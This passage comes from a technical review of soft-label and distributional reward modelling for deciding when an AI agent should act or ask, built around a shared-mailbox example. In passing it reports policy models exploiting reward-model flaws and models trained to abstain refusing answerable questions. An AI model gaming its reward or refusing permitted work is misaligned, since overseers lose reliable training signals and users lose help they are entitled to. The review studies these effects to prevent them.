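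Developers can also get more information from each person. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) had people give probabilities when labelling images, and found that this gave similar benefits with significantly fewer annotators. But an annotator who is 70% sure that the agent should ask is reporting their own confidence, which may differ from the share of annotators who would agree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each of two responses, and averaged their estimates. This method asks about the share directly, but it relies on annotators judging other people's opinions well.

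### From a share to a decision

The agent must still either act or ask. If it chooses at random in proportion to a 60/40 prediction, it will treat two identical requests differently 48% of the time. Pochampally's Brier scores reward this mixture because they measure closeness to the votes, not the quality of the decisions.

A consistent agent needs a decision rule. Let P be the probability that the agent should escalate, *a* the cost of a needless escalation and *b* the cost of a missed one. Escalating costs (1 − P)*a* on average, and not escalating costs P*b*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

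P > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With losses of 1 and 9, the threshold is 0.1. If P is 0.6 in the mailbox case, the average loss per case is 0.4 for always asking, 5.4 for always acting, and 2.4 for choosing between asking and acting at random in a 60/40 ratio.

Soft labels have their clearest advantage over majority labels when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose 20% of the pool would say "ask" about one case and 2% about another. The majority label is "act" for both, but with a threshold of 0.1, the agent should ask in the first case and act in the second, if the shares can stand in for P.

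Small panels make this advantage hard to use. Three annotators will all say "act" about the first case 51% of the time. With one imaginary vote on each side, zero votes for "ask" out of three becomes an estimate of 0.2, which is above the threshold. Under this prior, the agent would escalate after a unanimous vote for "act" unless the panel had at least eight annotators. With half an imaginary vote for "ask" and four and a half for "act", which might suit a dataset where escalation is rare, the same three votes give an estimate of 0.06 and the agent acts. The decision here depends on the prior, so a developer with few votes per case needs to justify the prior as carefully as the costs.

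### When a vote share is not a probability

The rule requires the probability that the agent should escalate, but the developer only has the share of annotators who said it should. The two are equal if the right response is whatever the user wants, the annotators are a random sample of users, and the agent knows nothing else about the user it is serving. Then a 60% share means a 60% chance that this user would want the agent to escalate.

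When annotators are trying to find a correct answer, the share of votes for a label usually differs from the probability that the label is correct. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a six-to-four vote for "ask" by annotators who are each right 70% of the time makes "ask" correct with probability 0.845. A shared misconception can instead make the share too low. If every careful reader would say "ask", but only one annotator in 20 notices the word "permanently", the share for "ask" is 0.05 and the agent deletes the messages. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of how common the misconception is.

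If the rule is unclear, the share shows how many annotators read "tidy up" in a particular way. The developer can decide what the words cover, and the rule then either requires a question or doesn't. The annotators can also be the wrong people to survey. Suppose 5% of them would want the agent to ask, but half of the people who share mailboxes at work would. A threshold of 0.1 would then lead the agent to act when it should ask, even though the developer had correctly weighed the harm of a wrong action against the inconvenience of an unnecessary question.

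Annotators' votes may also already reflect how bad they think a mistake would be. Suppose again that all ten think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the team still wants some of the messages, but they split six to four because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be. A developer who takes the chance of a mistake to be 0.6 instead of 0.1, and then applies a heavy penalty for missed escalations, counts the seriousness of a mistake twice. It would be better to have annotators estimate how likely the team is to want the messages, and to set the penalty separately.

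### Predicting how people will divide

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The table gives the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, where lower is better. The simple baseline gave every item the most common distribution in the training data.

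| Judgment | Best system | Simple baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply ironic? (yes or no) | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| How sarcastic is it? (1 to 6) | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (−5 to 5) | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The second and third rows use Wasserstein distance, which counts how many points along the scale the predicted votes would have to move. The others add up the differences between predicted and actual shares. (Earlier competitions used cross-entropy, which is awkward as a score because even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split gets 0.673 instead of zero.)

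Irony is the closest of these tasks to a choice between acting and asking, and it shows the smallest improvement. With two labels, a distance of 0.422 means that the best system missed the share by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the simple baseline. Some of this error is unavoidable because irony items had only about five annotators each. Someone who knew that the pool was divided 60/40 would still miss the share in a random panel of five by about 17 points on average, or by about 12 if the pool were divided 90/10.

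The three best systems predicted each annotator's label and then combined these predictions into a distribution. Examples of an annotator's previous labels helped the systems based on large language models far more than facts such as age and gender did. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new annotators. The competition also didn't compare soft-label training with majority-label training, so its results show that disagreement is partly predictable, but not whether training on it leads to better decisions.

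### Emergency physicians and language models

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a closer match to escalation, tests language models' judgments of how urgently a patient needs care. The four levels are monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Twenty emergency physicians labelled 667 of the 914 cases, with five per case. A physician could choose two adjacent levels if both were defensible, in which case the soft label gives half of that physician's vote to each.

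Suppose one physician chooses "within weeks", one is torn between that and "within 48 hours", two choose "within 48 hours" and one chooses the emergency department. The soft label is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three levels. The panel's median is "within 48 hours". But if missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless emergency visit, and the share of votes is a reasonable estimate of the probability of an emergency, 0.2 is enough to send the patient in. Here too, the harm of a missed emergency could be counted twice, because physicians presumably consider it when they vote.

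Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 across all 667 cases and 0.041 across the 217 with the widest disagreement. For those 217, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the physicians' distribution with five answers from each of 12 models. On average, a model's answers were between 0.816 and 0.957 levels away from the physicians' distribution, and they were more concentrated on a single level. Pooling 15 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.738, but a single level still received most of the pooled answers in 91.2% of these cases. The physicians' votes were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%.

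That contrast probably overstates the models' false confidence. The researchers chose these cases because one panel of five physicians had disagreed about them, so a new panel would probably disagree somewhat less. No second panel labelled the cases, so it is unclear how closely even another group of physicians would match the first group's distribution. Still, a single label would be hard to defend for the most divided cases. Another emergency physician reviewed 20 of them and chose the panel's median level for only six.

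In the cases with clear answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were about equally accurate, at 79.3% and 78.0%, but they tended to err in opposite directions. Gemini recommended care that was too urgent in 18.2% of cases and not urgent enough in 2.5%. GPT-5-mini recommended care that was too urgent in 5.5% and not urgent enough in 16.5%. If recommending care that is not urgent enough counts nine times as much as the opposite error, GPT-5-mini's total weighted error is nearly four times Gemini's. Every model also underestimated urgency more often when it wrote a normal reply than when it chose a level from the list, and Gemini's rate rose from 2.5% to 16.5%. A model that matched the physicians' shares perfectly when choosing a level could therefore still recommend less urgent care in conversation.

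### Whether soft labels train better models

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on original labels, on majority labels from new annotations, and on soft labels from the same new annotations. This separates the benefit of correcting bad labels from the benefit of keeping the split in votes. On a set of ambiguous images, soft labels improved accuracy by a further 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points over the new majority labels. The improvement was smaller on MNIST, a standard set of mostly legible handwritten digits. Accuracy meant choosing the annotators' most common label, so keeping minority votes also helped the models predict the majority label.

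Training on preferences has produced more mixed results. Developers often have only one vote for each pair of responses, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model simulate ten votes per pair. They trained the reward model to aim for a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the simulated votes agreed. On requests with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and annotators' estimates of public preference rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On requests with one correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. These figures come from only 150 pairs.

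*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shows that fitting the vote share well can make a system worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a system without a separate reward model. It calculates an implied chance, ρ, that people prefer the first response by comparing the system's current probability of producing each response with its probability before training. Ordinary DPO pushes the system towards the first response with strength 1 − ρ, so the push never quite reaches zero. Conservative DPO uses the soft label p and pushes with strength p − ρ, which reaches zero when ρ equals the vote share, as in the cross-entropy derivation.

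The paper proposes a third method, geometric DPO, which multiplies the push by 2p − 1. A unanimous pair keeps its full weight, a 60/40 pair gets a fifth of it, and an even split has no effect. The method also shrinks the gap between the two responses by the same factor when calculating ρ. The table shows the push for a 60/40 pair, with the other settings equal, and how often each trained system's plans for everyday tasks beat those of a larger model.

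| Method | Push at ρ = 0.5 | Push at ρ = 0.6 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.10 | 0 | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO | 0.10 | about 0.10 | 85.5% |

Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the rater would prefer, but it produced the weakest plans. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two tasks. The system writes the plan it considers most likely, so predicting accurately how preferences divide doesn't help if that plan is poor. The gap was much smaller on conversations about harmful requests, the dataset closest to decisions about refusing. Win rates there were 75.4% for ordinary DPO, 75.0% for conservative DPO and 77.7% for geometric DPO.

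A 60/40 label doesn't make a system trained with conservative DPO ask 60% of the time. The implied preference, ρ, depends on a setting, β, that controls how far the system can move from its starting point. If β is 0.1, reaching ρ = 0.6 multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 58. Whether the system then asks depends largely on how it behaved before training.

In these experiments, a language model, PaLM 2-L, not human annotators, supplied both the soft and binary labels, and it also judged the results. The evidence therefore supports giving close pairs less weight in training, but it doesn't establish that human vote shares would have the same effect. For an agent that must decide when to escalate, a more cautious approach is to use soft labels to predict how annotators' votes will split and apply a separate decision rule to that prediction.

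### Mistakes that survive in the shares

Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes along with their real differences. Suppose every annotator would say "act" about a harmless case after a careful reading, but each mistakenly says "escalate" 10% of the time. The soft labels will average 0.1 for "escalate", while a majority vote of three would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. When disagreement is purely random error, majority vote gives the more accurate target. The problem is worse when one mistake is more serious than the other. If wrongly acting is nine times as bad as escalating needlessly, the threshold for escalating is 0.1, which the average label already reaches. If the annotators were slightly more careless, the agent would escalate every harmless case.

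A developer who knows the rate of slips can correct for it. If annotators flip their label at rate ε in either direction, and s is the observed share, the share without slips is

p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.1, an observed share of 0.1 becomes 0, and the mailbox's 0.6 becomes 0.625. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar correction for preference training, called robust DPO, which subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels from the loss. Both corrections fail when ε is 0.5, because the labels then contain no information. The guide puts most real error rates between 0.05 and 0.2. The developer should measure the rate by having people relabel cases, because the rate at which annotators disagree with each other would count their real differences as slips.

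Another option is to give unreliable annotators less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 people who compared responses for the MultiPref dataset. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the responses, one model scored 41.1 with this method and 36.7 with ordinary DPO. Most of the reliability estimates were high, but a sizeable minority were low. It is unclear from the improvement whether the people with low estimates were careless or had unusual preferences, an ambiguity that also affects Dawid and Skene's model.

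Rare votes aren't necessarily mistakes. For one pair of sentences in *VariErr NLI*, 72 of 100 earlier annotators said the second sentence followed from the first, 25 said it might or might not be true, and 3 said it contradicted the first. The three may have misread the sentences or noticed something the others missed. Asking annotators to review their own labels is a better way to correct mistakes than changing votes because they are unpopular. If three of the four people who said "act" about the mailbox notice the word "permanently" and switch to "ask", the soft label for "ask" should rise from 0.6 to 0.9. If all four still say "act", it should stay at 0.6. A majority label would be "ask" in both cases.

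## Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A soft label records how annotators divided over one case. A reward model also scores responses that no annotator has seen, but an ordinary one gives each response a single number. A distributional reward model predicts a distribution of scores, so it can distinguish a response that everyone finds tolerable from one that half the annotators want and half reject.

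### What one score per response leaves out

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose response A asks before deleting the messages in a shared mailbox and response B deletes them without asking. A six-to-four vote for A corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a nine-to-one vote corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. A model trained on every vote can therefore represent a close vote as a small gap.

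But a small gap can mean either that annotators see little difference between the responses or that they feel strongly in opposite directions. A developer could safely ignore the choice only in the first case.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include who the annotator was, what they assumed about the case, and which instructions they were following. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This average largely ignores how strongly people prefer a response.

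In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the minority. The same could happen when an assistant learns whether to ask before deleting mail. Suppose a question would mildly annoy 60% of users, a loss of 1 each, and save the other 40% from losing mail worth 20 to them. Asking is better by 7.4 on average (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1), yet 60% of comparisons would favour deleting without asking.

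Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average strength of preference from comparisons alone, however many there are. The ranking matches the average if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, so carelessness distorts the ranking less than a real division of interests does. They don't claim that averaging is always better, because it gives a lot of weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

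### Adding a standard deviation

The mean-variance model treats each response's reward as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the two rewards are independent, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose asking has a mean 0.5 higher than deleting, and both have a standard deviation of 1.4. The ratio is 0.5/1.98, or 0.25, and the predicted vote for asking is 60%. If the difference is 0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.14, the ratio and the prediction are the same. A plain vote on the pair fixes only this ratio, so the model can't tell which description is right.

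Comparing a response with many others helps a model detect a wide spread of judgments. In a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option had a value between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth that value, while those at 0.8 or above were worth double half of the time and nothing otherwise. An option at 0.9 therefore beats every option below 0.8 about half of the time, and only a wide spread can explain why it does no better against poor options than against good ones. The mean-variance model detected the wide spreads. A Bradley-Terry model would rank the 0.9 option (Borda count 0.5) below one at 0.7 (Borda count 0.8), although the 0.9 option is worth more on average.

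Many preference datasets have only two responses per request, so they provide much less of this information. Even with many comparisons, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse quality labels to supply information that the comparisons lack.

Another remedy is to ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps the difference between two rewards to the labels that annotators choose. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. This mapping gives very different predictions for the two descriptions of the mailbox pair.

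| | Divisive pair | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of each response | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Predicted vote for asking, without ties | 60% | 60% |
| Asking significantly better | 31% | 0% |
| Asking slightly better | 19% | 1% |
| Tied | 19% | 99% |
| Deleting slightly better | 15% | under 1% |
| Deleting significantly better | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues train the model by minimising the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and these predictions. If p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is its predicted probability, the KL divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the labels. It differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so minimising it is soft-label training with five labels instead of two.

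Suppose that four of the ten mailbox annotators significantly prefer asking, two slightly prefer asking, one slightly prefers deleting, and three significantly prefer deleting. The KL divergence is then about 0.27 for the divisive description and 1.89 for the near-tie. (Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to every predicted probability and rescale, which keeps the divergence finite.) With plain votes, the two descriptions would have had the same loss.

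Their model also allows for correlation between the rewards, because an annotator who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, they estimate this correlation from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

### Why annotators preferred different responses

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets originally published with only combined labels, and released the individual annotators' labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A difference of one point between the two responses' scores counts as a slight preference, and two or more as a significant one.

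Preferences count as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them chose ties or slight preferences. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping lists of causes, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

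| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

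One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Annotators most often disagreed about length. In MultiPref, they disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse. For example, one user asked why Latinos are "privileged". One response gently qualified the premise, while the other apologised and rejected it. HelpSteer2 had no such disagreements, probably because of the requests it contains. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

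The samples are small, so 4% or 5% is only a handful of pairs. The row for errors counts mistakes by the chatbot that annotators missed or weighed differently, not how often annotators clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues' claim that less than a quarter of disagreement was pure error seems to rest on this row. Nobody asked the annotators to label the pairs again, so the list shows that most splits have an understandable cause, but not that they would recur.

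### Detecting divided pairs

Ordinary reward models tended to favour one response about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a preference, and 1.34 points apart when they were sharply divided.

Zhang and colleagues compared several reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 500 test pairs from each dataset. Preference accuracy is how often an annotator chose the response with the higher expected reward. AUROC, the same AUC measure used for HealthBench, here measures how well a model distinguishes pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

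For a Bradley-Terry model, they treated a smaller gap as a sign of division. For the mean-variance models, they treated a lower value of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) as a sign of division, with λ chosen on separate data. The classification model, which was possible only for HelpSteer2, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and rates a response as divisive when the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5 is high.

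| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, plain preferences | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classification | n/a | n/a | 0.659 | 0.648 |

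The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance at finding divided pairs, even when trained on every vote. The mean-variance model with graded labels did better at this and predicted preferences just as accurately.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Suppose 11% of pairs are divided and the model's scores for divided and agreed pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread. A threshold that flagged a tenth of the agreed pairs would catch only about 19% of the divided ones. Roughly one flagged pair in five would be divided, compared with one in nine overall. The scores may be useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but they are far too weak for deciding whether a particular request is contested.

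The test sets were also small. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref pairs were sharply divided, the AUROC depends on about 55 of them and has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The advantage over Bradley-Terry is probably real, but the difference between 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 is too small to be meaningful.

The table also does not isolate the benefit of graded labels. The mean-variance model trained on plain preferences uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which also treats the two rewards as independent. Its accuracy of 0.533 is surprisingly low, because a model of this kind predicted helpfulness preferences as well as a standard one in their experiments. The training setup may explain part of the gap.

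### How model judges treat refusals and questions

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare chatbots, and these judges also tend to choose a winner when people are divided. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner in 76.0% of pairs where annotators sharply disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

When annotators had disagreed and one response complied while the other refused, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that didn't (77% to 12%), while a flat statement of inability usually lost (22% to 71%). On underspecified requests from another dataset, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

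Zhang and colleagues also used their classification model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for the requests most likely to divide people. They read the 50 highest-ranked examples and found 21 in which some responses complied and others refused, and 8 with an underspecified request. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21. In 6 of the 8 underspecified examples, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost in 5 of those.

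Five out of six is very little evidence, since the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. The 21 cases are more convincing, but they come from the top of a list ranked by divisiveness and may not represent refusals in general. Newer judges may also behave differently from those in a 2025 paper.

Even so, developers should check for this bias before using a judge to evaluate abstention. A company might decide that its assistant should refuse whenever a substantial minority thinks it should, or that its agent should always ask about ambiguous deletions. The judge could give such a system a lower score for following its policy. If the company also used the judge's verdicts as training data, the system would learn to comply more and ask less. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive examples from benchmarks of general ability. Removing them from a test of abstention would eliminate many of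 the cases it is meant to cover, so its designers need to state which policy the judge should apply.

### Quantiles and mixtures

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can represent wide disagreement but not an even split between annotators who scored a response 1 and those who scored it 5. A classification model can represent that split directly if annotators score each response.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes predicting quantiles of the reward. A quantile is the value below which a given share of scores falls. To estimate the 0.1 quantile, quantile regression penalises a prediction that is one point too high nine times as much as one that is one point too low. This pushes the prediction down until only about a tenth of scores fall below it.

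Suppose ten annotators rate two responses. Seven give deleting the messages a 5 and three give it a 1, while five give asking a 4 and five give it a 3. Deleting has the higher mean, at 3.8 against 3.5, but its 0.1 quantile is 1, compared with 3 for asking. The paper suggests using the predicted distribution for risk-aware training, in which a developer penalises responses that may have very low rewards.

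The reward model in *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the dataset of chatbot ratings with the same name) combines several normal distributions. Each comes from an "expert" that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every response, and a router weights the experts according to the request. For the mailbox, one expert might give higher scores to responses that save the user's time, and another to responses that protect the team's messages.

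In the first stage of training, the experts learn from pairs of responses. For each expert, the chance of preferring the winning response is approximately

logistic((μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_w² + σ_l²)))

where w and l stand for the winning and losing responses. A larger standard deviation moves the prediction towards 50% and weakens the effect of the pair on the expert's means. With both standard deviations at 1.4, the push is about 37% weaker than with none, for the same predicted probability. An expert can therefore learn mainly from pairs that fit its own pattern. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed and only the router learns.

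PRISM predicted preferences on five attributes of HelpSteer2 responses with an average accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 76.3% for a Bradley-Terry model. The comparison favours PRISM, because it was trained with labelled context that the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model with the same kind of supervision, reached 78.3%. On helpfulness alone, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly more accurate than PRISM (78.4% against 77.2%).

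Zhou and colleagues also used PRISM's rewards to train three small language models. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the models' win rates rose early and then collapsed, a sign that they were exploiting flaws in the reward. Training with PRISM's full distribution was steadier. On Arena-Hard, a separate test, the strongest of the three models scored 20.2 with the full distribution, 19.2 with only the weighted means, and 19.1 with Bradley-Terry rewards. Information about spread seems to help a little.

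Zhou and colleagues say that their model's separate experts capture valid differences in preference, while its standard deviations capture uncertainty caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise. That distinction would be very useful for deciding which disagreements to keep. However, they used existing datasets to simulate inconsistent annotators, and didn't check the experts against repeated labels from real people. Some experts are better at judging humour and others at judging factual accuracy, which shows that the model can separate criteria, but not that it can tell a careless annotator from a cautious one.

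The standard deviation also has a different meaning in PRISM. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it for variation that would remain even with unlimited data, because people or their instructions differ. In PRISM it is meant to show that an expert is unsure, and it was about 25% higher on unfamiliar data. A developer who penalises a high standard deviation could therefore be avoiding contested responses with Siththaranjan and colleagues' model and unfamiliar ones with PRISM.

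More flexible models can predict distributions with several peaks without using a fixed set of experts. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions had several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more. It used the individual HelpSteer2 labels that Zhang and colleagues released, so in this respect its evidence is closer to real disagreement than PRISM's.

### Training against a low quantile

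A developer can make a system more cautious by rewarding it according to a low quantile of the predicted spread instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include this instruction, which makes it hidden context.

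Their models detected the conflict without being given information about it. The measure r² is the share of variation in predicted rewards that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot produce something harmful). The table shows how often each model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary requests.

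| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, using the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Classification, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Classification, using the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers switched to the low quantile. In one example, the user asks for an encyclopaedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful article has a higher mean reward than the refusal because it is more helpful, but it also has a larger variance because it does badly on harmlessness. At the 0.01 quantile, the refusal has the higher reward.

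These figures measure how reward models rank answers, not how chatbots trained on them behave. Helpfulness accuracy is also a weak check on over-intervention, because a reward model could rank two helpful answers correctly and still score a needless refusal above both.

Whether a low quantile favours abstention depends on how much abstaining divides annotators. For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ, so asking has the higher reward only when

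μ_act − μ_ask < 2.33 (σ_act − σ_ask)

The table applies this rule to three invented sets of predictions.

| Acting (mean, standard deviation) | Asking (mean, standard deviation) | 0.01 quantiles (acting, asking) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.33, −0.66 | Ask |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 | −1.33, −1.83 | Act |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.2 | −0.60, −1.79 | Act |

In the last row, asking has the higher mean, but acting scores higher at the low quantile. This could happen if some annotators considered a question essential and others found it infuriating, while nearly everyone thought acting was tolerable. Risk-averse training would then make the agent ask less than the average annotator wants.

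In the MultiPref results, annotators often disagreed about which of two refusals was better, so a refusal can have a wide spread of judgments even when everyone agrees that the system should refuse. Training against a low quantile would push the system towards the wording that offends the fewest people, or towards complying if every refusal divides annotators more than complying does. A developer could reduce this problem by having annotators judge the decision to abstain separately from the wording of the refusal.

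It also matters which response the model predicts to be divisive, and comparisons of a single pair can't settle this. The comparisons depend only on the sum σ_A² + σ_B², so graded labels can show that a pair is divisive but not which response is responsible. In the divisive mailbox pair, both standard deviations were 1.4. If they were 0.56 for asking and 1.9 for deleting, the predicted labels would be almost the same, but asking would score higher at the 0.01 quantile. If the two values were swapped, deleting would score higher. The model may learn the difference from similar responses in other pairs, but separate scores for each response, as in HelpSteer2, provide more direct evidence.

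Four or five annotators per response are too few to show how the most dissatisfied 1% would score it, so a reward based on the 0.01 quantile depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If annotators gave low scores because they misread the case, their mistakes would strongly affect the reward. A penalty for spread also doesn't distinguish a wrongful deletion from an annoying question, whereas a developer using soft labels has to state how much worse one is than the other to set the threshold.

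### How little has been tested on escalation

There appears to be little research on distributional reward models for escalation. The studies above mostly concern general chat, and the only kinds of abstention they cover are refusals and a few clarifying questions. None of their results comes from an agent that had to decide whether to ask for permission or refer a case to someone else.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) is closer in subject, but its labels come from language models rather than people. Four model judges agreed almost perfectly when classifying the answering behavior of 2,400 responses (Fleiss' kappa 0.998). They agreed much less on whether the answers were faithful to the retrieved sources (0.379), partly because 86% of the answers had the same label. Neither figure measures how much lawyers would disagree about whether the system should have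 answered.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain using questions already marked as answerable or unanswerable, so it doesn't need to predict a spread of opinions. When the reward had no penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model refused more of them and its accuracy on them fell sharply. Adding a penalty reversed much of this. The larger of the two penalties tested worked better, and performance on unanswerable questions stayed strong. Risk-averse training that uses a low quantile of predicted judgments could cause the same problem if that quantile happened to favour asking, unless the reward also penalised needless questions.

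To test this directly, researchers could have a panel of perhaps 15 or more annotators per case score acting and asking separately in cases like the mailbox. They could then compare the predicted spreads with those of a second panel, and train some agents on the mean score, some on a low quantile, and some with an explicit penalty for each kind of mistake. Counting both wrongful actions and needless questions would show whether training on the quantile made an agent more careful or only replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

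## Recorded reasons behind the labels

A wide spread of predicted scores shows that people disagree about a response, but neither the spread nor the labels show why. In the shared mailbox case, the six annotators who say "ask" could have different reasons. Some might think that the request to tidy up didn't authorise deletion. Others might accept deletion but find it unclear which threads are "old". Others might believe that an agent should get approval before doing anything it can't undo.

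Each reason calls for a different correction. If the user never authorised deletion, the agent should learn to ask for permission. If "old" is ambiguous, it should learn to ask for a date. If irreversible acts always need approval, it should learn to confirm even a direct order to delete. The developer can't tell from six identical labels which of these to teach, but could tell from labels on slightly different versions of the case.

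| Reason for "ask" | Original case | User says "delete the old threads" | User says "tidy up the threads from before 2024" | Agent moves the threads to a recoverable Trash folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion was never authorised | Ask | Act | Ask | Ask |
| "Old" is ambiguous | Ask | Ask | Act | Ask |
| Irreversible acts need approval | Ask | Ask | Ask | Act |

Annotators with opposite labels can also share a principle, as when they disagree only about whether the team has another copy of its mail.

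### What to record

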